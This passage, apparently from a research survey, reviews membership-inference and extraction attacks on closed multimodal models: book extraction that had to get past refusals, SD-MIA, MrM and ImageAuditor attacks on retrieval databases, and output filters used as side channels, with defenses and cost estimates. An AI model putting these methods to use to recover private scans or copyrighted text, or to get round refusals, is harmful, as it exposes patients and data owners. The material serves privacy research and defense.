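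One of the tested models, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model with public weights, often responded that the clues for non-members seemed random or unrelated. A fairer test would use real people absent from the training data and their own clues. Such people are hard to find for a large model, but a developer could leave some out on purpose, as Hintersdorf and colleagues did with actors. Zhu and Yang did not test a closed model.

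### Extracting long passages from commercial models

Exact wording in a model's output is stronger evidence that it was trained on a text than facts from that text, if the match is long enough. According to Cooper, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and the prompt must not supply the matching text.

Nasr and colleagues applied this standard to ChatGPT in 2023. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting books from production language models* that the group got GPT-3.5 to output training data with prompts unrelated to that data. Nasr's group did not know what OpenAI had trained on, so they checked the output for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. In 2024, Rando and Tramèr reported extracting pieces of *New York Times* articles from a version of ChatGPT they had fine-tuned,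 according to Cooper.

Ahmed and colleagues went further and tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Apart from a short opening, usually a sentence or two, they supplied none of the book's text. They then compared the output with the book and counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words. Small differences, such as a changed word, did not break a passage. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

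| Model | Share of the book extracted | Did the researchers have to get past refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report the best run, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized.

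Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Recovery would probably be even lower for an average book, because the researchers mainly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized. All four commercial models tested are now at least a generation old.

If a model can write out nearly the whole text of a book in order, that is far stronger evidence that it trained on the book than any AUC in the earlier sections, and it requires no set of comparable non-members. A shorter extract supports a narrower claim, because a famous 100-word passage may appear on hundreds of websites and the model could have learned it without training on the book. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim membership only for the extracted text, except where they recovered a whole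 book. Even a whole book does not show whether the company bought a copy or downloaded a pirated one.

### When short matches add up to a large number

A 2026 dispute shows how the choice of length can change a result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned versions of commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper, who worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid.

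The paper divided each book into excerpts and gave the model a detailed summary of each one. The model then wrote 100 passages from each summary. Every run of at least five words that also occurred anywhere in the book counted towards the total, unless the summary also contained it. With so many attempts, some five-word matches are likely to occur by chance, as the calculation at the start of this section suggests.

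The summaries make such matches even more likely. If a summary mentions a heron, reeds and the time of day, a capable model may reproduce part of the original sentence without having memorized it. Removing exact five-word overlaps with the summary does not prevent this.

Cooper supports this criticism with results from the paper itself. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, but no output contained a match of more than 20 words with the excerpt it was based on. GPT-4o also scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, in an experiment that the paper says showed almost no extraction.

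The paper has no control set of books published after the models were trained. If the same procedure gave 20% coverage for those books, a similar figure for an older book would not be evidence of memorization. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest passages, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are real extraction, and disputes only how much of each book the models had memorized.

### Versions that use images

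N-gram Coverage, the two attacks from 2026 and the book extractions all used text prompts in their published tests. KCMP is in effect an image quiz, with questions about hidden parts of a picture. Its AUC of about 0.57 on closed models is a better guide to how well an attacker can detect pretraining photographs than Pop Quiz's 0.873 on recently fine-tuned text.

Pinto and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to extraction. According to Duarte and colleagues, Pinto's team removed important text from images of documents and then asked models about it. The models could sometimes supply the missing information, including sensitive details.

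This approach is promising because documents often contain details that nobody could work out from the rest of the page. If an attacker covers a six-digit invoice number, a model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, provided the number is random and does not appear elsewhere. A covered object in a photograph is usually much easier to guess. The owner of a scanned document could run this test on a closed model with text-only access, but a failure would not show that the model had never trained on the document.

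An attacker could also adapt N-gram Coverage by sending the model a photograph and the first few words of its published caption. This would work only if the developer had trained on that caption rather than a replacement.

### Closed image generators

An image generator can reproduce a training picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues extracted individual training images from two early generators, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, in 2023. For a photographer, a close copy is better evidence of training than recognition. If the output repeats the incidental details of a picture, such as the positions of the leaves behind a heron, the generator almost certainly trained on some copy of it. A plain logo or a product on a white background is less conclusive, because a detailed prompt might be enough to produce it.

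A generator's failure to reproduce an image is weak evidence that the image was not in its training data, so researchers have also developed membership scores for generators. *Privacy Threats in Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) presents an attack that gives Stable Diffusion an image and a text prompt, then compares the outputs with that image. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an attack that also uses only the final images but targets fine-tuned generators.

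Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, argue that altering an image is a poor way to test whether it was in a model's pretraining data. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If the user supplies an image, an encoder first compresses it, which removes much of a small alteration, and the added noise then hides most of what remains. The model adds no noise to the text description at any step.

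Their attack, SD-MIA, therefore changes the description:

1. The attacker takes the target image's caption, or has another model write one.
2. GPT-5 rewrites the caption in three ways, by changing the wording, the artistic style or the content.
3. The generator draws each new caption ten times.
4. The attacker uses CLIP to compare the results with the target image, and averages the closest matches.
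5. The attacker subtracts the score for the original caption.

In symbols, if $x$ is the target image, $c$ its caption, $\hat{c}$ the rewritten captions and $s$ the similarity score,

$$\text{SD-MIA score} = s(x, \hat{c}) - s(x, c)$$

Qi and colleagues assume that a generator trained on the image will keep drawing something like it when the caption changes a little, so the score should stay near zero. For an image outside the training data, changing the caption should move the results further from the target. If the similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.78 for one image and from 0.80 to 0.65 for another, the first is more likely to have been in the training data.

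On three early versions of Stable Diffusion, SD-MIA had an AUC of about 0.66 and identified 14% to 17% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. These tests used LAION-MI, the comparatively unbiased test set described earlier, so SD-MIA probably does detect membership, but its result for a single image is weak evidence. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about 3% of the flagged images would be members. With sets of 30 images, the AUC rose above 0.95.

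Qi and colleagues built another test set for newer and closed generators. Its members come from LAION, and its non-members are Flickr photographs from 2025 onwards. The team filtered the two groups to make their CLIP vectors similar, and a simple classifier using those vectors was right only 51.8% of the time.

The groups may still differ in ways this classifier missed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SD-MIA had an AUC of 0.669 on the new set, but two older attacks scored 0.421 and 0.347, compared with 0.516 to 0.555 on LAION-MI. A difference between the old and new pictures is a likely explanation for the scores below 0.5, as with the reversed scores on the VL-MIA photographs, and it could also have raised SD-MIA's score.

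The same doubt applies to the tests on closed services. Qi and colleagues report that SD-MIA beat an earlier text-and-image attack on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and conclude that reliable inference is feasible on such systems. But they had to assume that these models were trained on the LAION images, and SD-MIA may have done better only because it is more sensitive to differences between LAION and recent Flickr photographs.

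SD-MIA also depends on the generator receiving the attacker's wording unchanged. A service that rewrites prompts may turn two slightly different captions into the same instruction, or add details that neither contained. The attacker would then be measuring the effect of the rewriting along with any effect of training.

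## Attacks on private images connected after training

Companies often connect their own images to a closed model after its developer has trained it. A hospital, for example, might want an assistant that compares a new scan with earlier ones. One way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation. The company keeps its images in a database, and when a user sends a request, a retriever finds the most similar ones and the service adds them to the model's prompt. The other way is fine-tuning, in which the company has the model trained further on its own examples.

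Someone who can use the service may be able to find out whether the company's collection contains a particular image, such as a named patient's scan.

### Why the generated text is enough

Attackers who see only text struggle to detect pretraining data because one image among billions barely changes the model. A retrieved image is in the prompt while the model writes its answer, so the model can read details from it. A fine-tuning set is small, and the model trains on it last. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason tuning data is easier to detect.

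An attack on a retrieval database can still fail if the retriever doesn't select the image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ImageAuditor*, describe this with a simple formula. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the attacker's query retrieves the target image when the database contains it. The attack's scores then have the distributions

$$F_{\text{member}} = \rho\,F_{\text{hit}} + (1-\rho)\,F_{\text{miss}}, \qquad F_{\text{non-member}} = F_{\text{miss}}$$

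A stored image that the retriever misses cannot affect the answer, so it looks exactly like an image that was never stored. It follows that

$$\text{AUC} = \rho\,\text{AUC}_{\text{hit}} + \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

where $\text{AUC}_{\text{hit}}$ is the AUC when retrieval succeeds. If the query retrieves the image only a third of the time, the AUC cannot exceed 0.67, however clearly the model describes what it receives.

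### How MrM works

An attacker who uploads an exact copy of an image will probably retrieve the stored one, but cannot tell which of the two the model is describing. Hiding most of the upload would solve that problem, but the retriever might no longer find the original. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MrM*, hide one object at a time:

1. An object detector, SAM 2, finds the main objects in the image. The attacker makes a copy for each object with that object blacked out.
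2. A small vision-language model on the attacker's own computer guesses what each black patch hides. The attacker keeps the copies on which this model is most uncertain and gives the right answer a low probability.
3. The attacker uploads each remaining copy to the service and asks what is hidden. Most of the picture is unchanged, so the retriever should still find the original if it is in the database.
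4. The attacker repeats the question until the model names the object or a limit is reached, and counts the attempts.
5. The attacker adds up the attempts for all the hidden objects. A low total is evidence that the database contains the image.

The attack prompt in the 2025 preprint of *MrM* instructs the model to look at the same position in the reference images and reply with only a word or phrase. The attack therefore tests whether the model can copy a detail from a retrieved image, which doesn't require the model to have memorized anything.

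The choice of which objects to hide matters because a model can often guess what is missing. In one of the preprint's examples, an older attack hid half of a picture that was not in the database, and the model still described the scene well enough that the attack wrongly classified the picture as a member. MrM hid only the horse and the bench in the same picture, and the model could not name them.

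To turn the number of attempts into a decision, Yang and colleagues assume that the model names a hidden object with probability $p_t$ on each attempt if the image is stored. For $K$ objects, the total number of attempts $S$ then has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{K}{p_t}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{K(1-p_t)}{p_t^2}$$

The attacker concludes that the image is not in the database if a stored image would rarely produce an $S$ that high, for instance less than 5% of the time. With three objects and a $p_t$ of 0.8, the expected total is 3.75, and the attacker rejects membership at six attempts or more.

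The 5% level limits how often the test misses a stored image but does not limit how often it wrongly identifies an image as stored. If the model could guess each object 30% of the time without the stored image, it would name all three within five attempts for 16% of non-members, and the test would count them as members. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but a model that has guessed "dog" once may well guess it again.

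### MrM's results on commercial models

Yang and colleagues built their own retrieval systems around eight commercial models, which they called through APIs. Two of them, Pixtral and InternVL-3, also have public weights. Each database held 5,000 images from either COCO or an older Flickr dataset, not the VL-MIA Flickr set discussed earlier. The test used 500 stored images and 500 others from the same collection.

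| Model | AUC, Flickr | Members caught at 5% false positives, Flickr | AUC, COCO | Members caught at 5% false positives, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.809 | 66.9% | 0.735 | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.854 | 75.0% | 0.820 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.832 | 66.8% | 0.842 | 57.2% |
| All eight models | 0.802 to 0.854 | 58.8% to 75.0% | 0.735 to 0.842 | 20.8% to 57.2% |

These scores are far higher than those for pretraining data. KCMP, which also hides objects, had an AUC of 0.566 on GPT-4o-mini when used to detect photographs in the model's training data.

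The Flickr AUCs also understate how useful the results are to an attacker. MrM caught 67% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, while the bell-curve model from the earlier sections predicts about 34% for an AUC of 0.809. This fits the formula for retrieval, in which some stored images give a clear signal and the rest give none. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's signal was less clear-cut.

If one candidate image in a hundred were in the database, 12% of the images flagged at GPT-4o-mini's Flickr rates would be members. If the odds were even, as when the attacker knows that a patient attended one of two hospitals, 93% would be. Pooling images in sets of five raised the attack's AUC against GPT-4o-mini to 0.97 on Flickr and 0.93 on COCO.

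The attack was somewhat weaker on small open models, which the preprint attributes to their difficulty reasoning about several images at once. Yang and colleagues did not test medical scans or satellite pictures, where many stored images look alike and the retriever may return the wrong one.

### Asking the model directly

A much simpler attack can work better. In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) uploaded an image and asked whether it was the same as any of the retrieved images, in original or altered form. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The retriever found the stored copy at least 99.5% of the time.

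On radiology images, the attack found 81% to 91% of the stored images with a precision of at least 99%. Precision fell to about 82% for InternVL3.5 on a collection with many pictures of the same objects. The attack produced no false positives against Qwen2.5-VL on the radiology images, but each run tested only 500 images that were not stored. That is too few to establish the very low false-positive rate needed for reliable results when stored images are rare.

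Direct questions worked much less well in Yang and colleagues' tests, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.72. Their systems included an instruction not to reveal anything about membership, which some of the commercial models apparently followed. The instruction had little effect on MrM because its question about a hidden object does not mention membership.

Al-Lawati and Wang also asked the models to copy the stored image's caption. The models returned the exact caption for 38% to 45% of the radiology images and 47% to 84% of a set of web images. In a hospital system, the caption could be a diagnosis, which an attacker who has only the patient's scan might learn.

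### Attacks without an uploaded image

Some services accept only text, so the attacker has to describe the target image well enough for the retriever to find it. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' tests on image generators that use a retrieved picture as a reference, a caption retrieved the stored picture only 53% of the time for COCO photographs and 33% for paintings.

ImageAuditor adds eight tokens to the request. The attacker tries many random combinations on a copy of the retriever's embedding model, keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target image's vector, and samples more combinations like them. This search doesn't query the service. The added tokens raised the retrieval rate to 96% for photographs and 93% for paintings.

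The attacker then compares the generated picture with the target, because these generators tend to copy their reference images. With four queries per image, the AUC was 0.91 for photographs and 0.87 for paintings, compared with 0.72 and 0.63 for captions alone. On a question-answering system, the attacker asks for a description of each retrieved image and looks for one that matches the target. This gave an AUC of 0.85 on a collection that includes film posters.

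All the generators were open models, and the attacker knew which embedding model the retriever used. With a different embedding model, the AUC fell to about 0.75 on the image generators.

An attacker may not need to have the image. In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sent 500 requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, connected to a database of 79,789 medical images. Each request combined random web text with an instruction to reproduce the retrieved image. The requests retrieved 101 different images, and Gemini redrew 81 of them almost exactly by one measure of pixel error and 46 by a stricter one. This is a serious leak, but the random requests retrieved only about one in 800 of the images in the database.

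### Attacks on fine-tuned models

No published study appears to have measured membership inference on a multimodal model fine-tuned on images through a provider's API. The Pop Quiz experiment on GPT-4o, described in the previous section, tested fine-tuning on text.

The closest evidence from images comes from small open models. Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues (*DocMIA*, 2025) attacked models of 0.2 to 1.3 billion parameters that answer questions about scanned documents. Their attacker sees only the model's answers but knows the training questions and the correct answers. The attacker trains a substitute model on the target's answers, then tunes it on one document at a time and measures how far its parameters have to move to reach the correct answers. A short distance counts as evidence that the document was in the target's training data.

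The best result was 82% accuracy, on a model called Donut. Checking only how well Donut answered the questions gave 81%, so the substitute model added little to the overall accuracy. It helped more when the false-positive rate was held to 3%, raising the share of documents detected from 16% to 23%. Other combinations of target and substitute did much worse, with one detecting only 1.3%.

These results show a real signal, but it is much less reliable than the signal from a retrieved image. Access to probabilities may make a large difference. The attack by Emelyanov and colleagues, which needs the loss on a known answer, reached an AUC of 1.000 on one fine-tuned video model.

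### What a positive result proves

A positive result from a retrieval attack is evidence that the database contains the image, or a close copy, at the time of the query. It does not show that the developer trained the model on the image. If the company deletes the image from the database, the signal should disappear, whereas the company would have to retrain a fine-tuned model to remove the signal.

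Researchers can also measure these attacks more reliably than attacks on pretraining data, because they build the database themselves. They know exactly which images are members and can take the non-members from the same collection. A court-appointed expert with access to a real service could delete the disputed image and repeat the query to learn how the system behaves without it. Doing the same for pretraining data would require training the whole model again.

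### Defenses for retrieval databases

Most of the defenses in these studies had limited effects, and the studies rarely measured what they cost ordinary users.

| Defense | Effect on attacks | Measured cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to reveal membership (Yang and colleagues) | Weakened direct questions but had little effect on MrM | None reported |
| Telling the model to refuse questions about retrieved examples (Al-Lawati and Wang) | No refusals from the open models | None reported |
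| Screening requests with another model (Al-Lawati and Wang) | None of five models flagged the membership question; two flagged the caption request as unsafe | None reported |
| Flipping, cropping, blurring or removing color from stored images (Yang and colleagues) | MrM still worked when the attacker tried the same changes | None reported |
| Rotating or flipping stored images (Al-Lawati and Wang) | F1 score of the direct question fell to 0.60 | None reported |
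| Placing the user's image before the retrieved ones (Al-Lawati and Wang) | Direct questions worked much less well on two of three models | None reported |
| Reordering results by how well their captions fit (Al-Lawati and Wang) | Exact copies of radiology captions fell from 78% to 45% on Qwen2.5-VL | The stored match reached the model 60% of the time instead of always |

The F1 score of 0.60 for rotation is hard to interpret. F1 combines precision with the share of members found, and an attacker who always answered "yes" would score 0.67 on this balanced test. But an attack that found 43% of the members with no false positives would also score 0.60, and that would be a serious leak.

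Screening is difficult because an attacker can make the questions look ordinary. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that an attack on text databases was rarely detected and still worked when the system rewrote the questions.

The service could instead check whether an upload nearly matches a stored image. An explicit refusal would confirm that the image is there, so the service would have to leave that image out of the prompt without telling the user. This would do little harm to a medical assistant meant to find similar cases, but it would ruin a tool meant to identify a product from its photograph. It would also have no effect on ImageAuditor, which uploads no image. Giving less detailed answers would make captions and descriptions harder to extract, but MrM needs only a single word, and the direct attack needs only a "yes".

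Per-user access control addresses the problem more directly. If the retriever searches only images that the user is allowed to open, an attack reveals nothing about any others. How much this limits the service depends on its purpose. Employees searching their own files would lose nothing, but a doctor could no longer compare a scan with those of other doctors' patients.

### Differentially private fine-tuning

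Access control within a database cannot remove what a fine-tuned model has already learned. Differential privacy limits this during training by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. For a guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, every membership attack on a single example must satisfy

$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attack with a 5% false-positive rate can identify at most 14% of members. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attack at that false-positive rate.

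The differential privacy guarantee is weaker for someone who contributes several examples. If it protects each image separately, $\varepsilon$ can be ten times as large for a patient with ten scans. The same problem arises when the training data has several questions about one document, as in DocMIA.

The noise also reduces accuracy, usually more on small datasets, so a company tuning a model on a few hundred scans could lose much of the benefit. If the provider runs the training, the company cannot add the noise itself and would need the provider to offer private tuning.

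Zhang, Yu and colleagues list differential privacy as an untested defense for image retrieval. It would be hard to apply because it requires that removing any one image from the database barely change the answer, whereas retrieval is often meant to base the answer on one particular image.

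## How output filters and refusals change the evidence

All the attacks described so far depend on seeing the model's output, which a filter or a refusal can hide. Closed services often use filters, which are separate software that can block a request or an answer. In a refusal, the model itself declines the request. A filter that compares answers with the training data can also help the attacker, because whether it blocks an answer reveals information about that data.

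### Blocks on recited text

Google's Gemini API stops an answer that looks too much like existing text. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists RECITATION as the code for this, alongside codes for harmful content and sensitive personal information. When a filter blocks an answer, the API clears the text but still returns the code. The recitation check is part of a default layer of protection that callers cannot configure.

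Output filters that block long verbatim passages remove an attacker's strongest evidence, but the protection is incomplete. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues extracted about three-quarters of a Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any filter running at the time let most of the book through.

If an attacker covers a home address on a scanned form and Gemini correctly supplies it, the personal-information filter may block the answer. The filter would presumably also block an address that Gemini had made up, so a block is not evidence that the form was in the training data.

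Attacks that need only short answers, such as KCMP (multiple choice) and MrM (single words or phrases), should pass both filters because their answers are too short to match any particular text.

### Why near-copies get through

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocks every exact copy of a listed sequence of tokens (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). They listed every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the public training data of the GPT-Neo text models. Whenever the next token would complete a listed sequence, the filter made the model choose a different token.

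Models with an output filter still wrote near-copies, changing a word or punctuation mark and then continuing the memorized passage. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which has its own filter, also produced training text with small errors or different spacing. In models without a filter, counting close matches as well as exact ones as much as doubled the measured amount of memorization. Ippolito and colleagues caution that their cut-off for a close match may include some cases that a person would reject and miss others that a person would count.

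An attacker who counts only long exact matches will therefore underestimate what a filtered model has memorized. Suppose a model reproduces a 50-token passage with every tenth token changed. The longest exact match is nine tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, it would produce one such run by chance once in 512 attempts, but all five runs in the right order only about once in 35 trillion. The near-copy is still strong evidence of memorization if the attacker compares the whole passage.

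These experiments covered text and code. An exact-match filter would be of little use for generated pictures, because a generator rarely reproduces a photograph pixel for pixel. A filter for pictures has to judge similarity, so it will block some pictures that aren't copies and miss some that are.

### Refusals to name people

According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude refuses to name people in images. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* describes the same rule for its Nova models and extends it to documents and videos. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash has named public figures in a photograph.

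Refusals stop identity inference on a chat model, because the attacker gets the same answer whether or not the model was trained on named pictures of the person. Attacks that ask for a film's title may be less affected, especially on frames without recognizable actors.

Refusals can also distort scores based on captions. A model that recognizes an actress may describe her only as a woman. Because CLIP associates many famous faces with names, that caption would probably get a lower CSA-MIA score than one that names her. If famous people appear more often among members than among non-members, the attack's AUC will fall even if the model has memorized just as much. No study described here has measured this effect.

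### Checks on generated images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks. A language model screens the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and pictures going into the generator, and then the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system on prompts designed to produce prohibited images. With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, the system blocked 21.9% of the attempts, produced an acceptable picture in 77.0%, and let a prohibited picture through in 1.09%.

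Ordinary prompts would trigger far fewer blocks. OpenAI reports results for nine policy categories, such as violence and political content, but not for copyright. The figures therefore don't show how often the service would block a close copy of a training photograph.

What an attacker can learn from a block depends on whether it occurs before or after the generator runs. A block on a finished image may reveal something about the generator's training data because it depends on what the generator produced, while a request rejected beforehand reveals nothing about that data. Google uses different codes for a celebrity detected in a prompt and one detected in a generated image. If the attacker named no one and uploaded no pictures of people, the second code suggests that the generator produced a recognizable face. The code does not identify the celebrity, and the detector may have made a mistake.

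Filtering generated images would also distort SD-MIA's results. If a filter removed the images most similar to the target, a memorized target would look less like training data when compared with the images that remained.

### Hidden reasoning

A model's reasoning may contain evidence that its final answer omits. For example, the model might identify a film in its reasoning but decline to give the title. Because callers see at most a summary of the reasoning, they may be unable to tell this refusal from a failure to recognize the film.

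The table shows which attacks each check is likely to affect. These are inferences from how the attacks work, since the providers' documents do not report tests of them.

| Check | Attacks it disturbs | Attacks it probably leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Block on recited text | Extraction of long passages, N-gram Coverage | Multiple-choice and one-word attacks |
| Refusal to name people | Identity inference, caption scores on pictures of people | Questions about objects and colors |
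| Check on generated images | Extraction of pictures, SD-MIA | Attacks that ask for a description |
| Hidden reasoning | Recognition attacks when the model withholds a name or title | Attacks that use only the final answer, with some added noise |

### When a block is evidence

Suppose that a recitation filter blocks the answer for 30% of members and 0.1% of non-members. These figures are invented, but they show how much an attacker could learn from a block:

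$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{block} \mid \text{member})}{P(\text{block} \mid \text{non-member})}$$

Suppose a filter blocks the output for 30% of members and 0.1% of non-members. One block then multiplies the odds of membership by 0.30/0.001, or 300. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a block raises the probability of membership from 1% to 75%. The absence of a block multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.999, or about 0.70, and lowers the probability from 1% to 0.7%.

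The result depends heavily on the 0.1% false-positive rate, which an outsider is unlikely to know. If the filter instead blocked 3% of non-members, perhaps because they contain stock phrases, a block would raise the probability of membership to only 9%. Reaching the 95% precision discussed in the first section would require a false-positive rate of about one in 6,300.

The absence of a block is weak evidence because a filter blocks text only if the model starts writing it and the text is on the filter's list. A list like Ippolito's, which includes only sequences that occur at least ten times, would usually omit the caption of a photograph that appeared once.

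In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of using an output filter to test whether text was in the training data. If the filter blocks every sequence from the training data, any sequence the service outputs was not in that data. To show that a sequence was in the data, the attacker also needs to know that the model would have written it without the filter.

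Debenedetti and colleagues used two methods to tell whether a filter had blocked an output. Copilot let users turn its filter on and off, so they could compare its answers with and without the filter. For a filter that users could not turn off, they repeated the target text in the prompt until any capable model would almost certainly continue it. If the continuation did not appear, the filter had probably blocked it. This second method works even if the model has not memorized the text.

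They tried this on Copilot with code added to a popular project at different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the code they tested from after October 2021. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around then, which matched the date for other OpenAI models of the time. The results for older code included some errors, partly because Copilot's filter seemed to use approximate matching.

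In a simulation, researchers added 1,000 private encryption keys to a filter for GPT-Neo but did not train the model on them, so the keys could leak only through the filter. By testing one possible token after another, the researchers recovered about 90% of the keys, which took an average of about 350,000 queries.

Differentially private training does not prevent this, because adding an example to the filter's list can completely change the service's answer even if the example barely changed the model. If a hospital fine-tuned a model with differential privacy and then added a filter listing its patients' records, the service as a whole would no longer have the privacy guarantee.

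Filters can also reveal what other customers have uploaded. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a defense that remembers images from all users and rejects new ones that closely resemble them, to catch people probing the model with many small variations. They uploaded 1,000 images that simulated users had already sent and 1,000 that nobody had, and the rejections separated the two groups perfectly. This shows whether an image is in the service's query history rather than its training data, which would still matter to a patient whose scan someone had uploaded.

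The experiments covered a coding assistant, text models with a simulated filter, and small images. They did not test a closed multimodal chat service.

### What Gemini's recitation blocks reveal

Gemini's recitation code looks like the kind of signal that Debenedetti and colleagues used, and developers have run into it while processing scans and audio. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee described extracting text from about 24,000 public PDFs from the US Food and Drug Administration. The API then began blocking many of the answers, although the prompt had not changed. It cited a patent application as the source. Someone replied on the forum that the code means the output may resemble text from copyrighted sources in the model's training data.

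If that explanation is right, a block is evidence about the training data, but not necessarily about the uploaded document. The FDA document and the patent application may just share some wording. An owner who took the block as proof that Google had trained on the PDF could be wrong.

Other reports suggest a high rate of false alarms. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer got blocks when reading text from documents that the company had permission to use. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, another got them repeatedly with the same prompt on files they had written themselves. A developer in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* traced blocks on noisy audio to repeated nonsense syllables such as "na na na". According to the same thread, an identical request may succeed on the next attempt, so a single block can be partly due to chance.

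In these cases the model was copying text from an upload, so it could trigger the filter without having memorized anything. This resembles Debenedetti's test with repeated text, and suggests that an attacker could run the same kind of test with scanned documents. But we can't estimate an error rate from these reports, because developers post about blocks and seldom about the thousands of requests that worked.

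The planted-code test described earlier could provide a valid false-positive rate. A publisher could write 1,000 random passages, publish one, and later ask Gemini to transcribe an image of each. If only the published passage triggered a block, the probability of this by chance would be at most one in 1,000. That result would show that the passage had reached the filter's reference data, which may differ from the model's training data. The test would fail if the filter ignored text that appears only once.

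### Bias from dropped refusals

Researchers who drop images that produce a refusal can change their results if refusals are more common among members or among images the model recognizes.

Suppose an attack would correctly identify 40 of 100 members and wrongly flag 5 of 100 non-members. The service refuses to answer about 30 of the members, all of them images that the model recognized and the attack would have identified. The measured true-positive rate then depends on how the researchers count the refusals:

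| Treatment of the 30 refusals | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 14% | 5% |
| Count them as "non-member" | 10% | 5% |
| Count them as "member" | 40% | 5% |

In general, if the service refuses a share $r$ of the members, and the attack would have identified a share $h$ of those, dropping them gives

$$\text{measured TPR} = \frac{\text{TPR} - rh}{1-r}$$

The measured rate is correct only when $h$ equals the attack's true rate. If the refusals had instead been for 30 of the 60 members that the attack would have missed, dropping those members would have raised the measured rate to 57%.

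Counting refusals as "member" works in this example only because the service never refuses a non-member. In practice, a model may refuse questions about a picture because it shows a face. If one group contains more portraits, the refusal rate will differ between the groups even if the model was trained on neither. Differences in date or subject cause the same problem, and a blind classifier could help detect it.

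A researcher may also score refusals by accident. Google notes that when its model itself declines to make an image, the API returns the same STOP code as for a normal answer, so a script that checks only the code would treat the refusal as ordinary output. With a vision-language model, the effect would depend on the attack. In ICIMIA, identical refusals for the clean and the blurred image would count as a perfect match and suggest membership, whereas in CSA-MIA a refusal would match the picture poorly and suggest non-membership.

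Refusals have also become harder to recognize. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from outright refusals towards what it calls "safe-completions", which can leave out part of an answer without declining the whole request. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss these omissions.

The same request may get different responses on different accounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model so that it can respond more conservatively to users flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flagged an account during an experiment, later answers might not be comparable with earlier ones.

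Published studies would be easier to interpret if they reported the number of refusals and blocks separately for members and non-members, and recalculated the results under each way of handling them. In extraction studies, a refusal makes the measured amount a lower limit, such as the 4.0% of a Harry Potter book that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from GPT-4.1.

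## How rate limits, cost and account rules change what is feasible

An attacker whose requests get past the filters still has to pay for them and stay within the provider's rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute. Whether these constraints matter depends mostly on how many calls the attack makes per image.

### Query budgets

The table gives the number of calls needed for 600 images (the size of the VL-MIA Flickr set) and the time they would take at an illustrative limit of 500 calls a minute.

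| Attack | Calls per image | Calls for 600 images | Time at 500 calls a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA-MIA | 1, plus 60 reference images in total | 660 | 1.3 minutes |
| ICIMIA | 2 | 1,200 | 2.4 minutes |
| Repeated descriptions | 10 | 6,000 | 12 minutes |
| KCMP | About 17 | 10,200 | 20 minutes |
| Sampling to estimate one word's probability | 9,900 | 5.94 million | 8.25 days |

The sampling figure is for a word with a probability of 1%, measured to within 10%. *DistractMIA* also takes ten calls per image, but the attacker first makes about 500 calls for each patch design they try.

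KCMP's 17 calls include only those made to the target model. Yin and colleagues report that preparing the questions takes about 22 seconds per image, using one GPU and the outside models. For 600 images, preparation takes 3.6 hours, roughly eleven times as long as questioning the target. A simplified version takes about 8 seconds per image.

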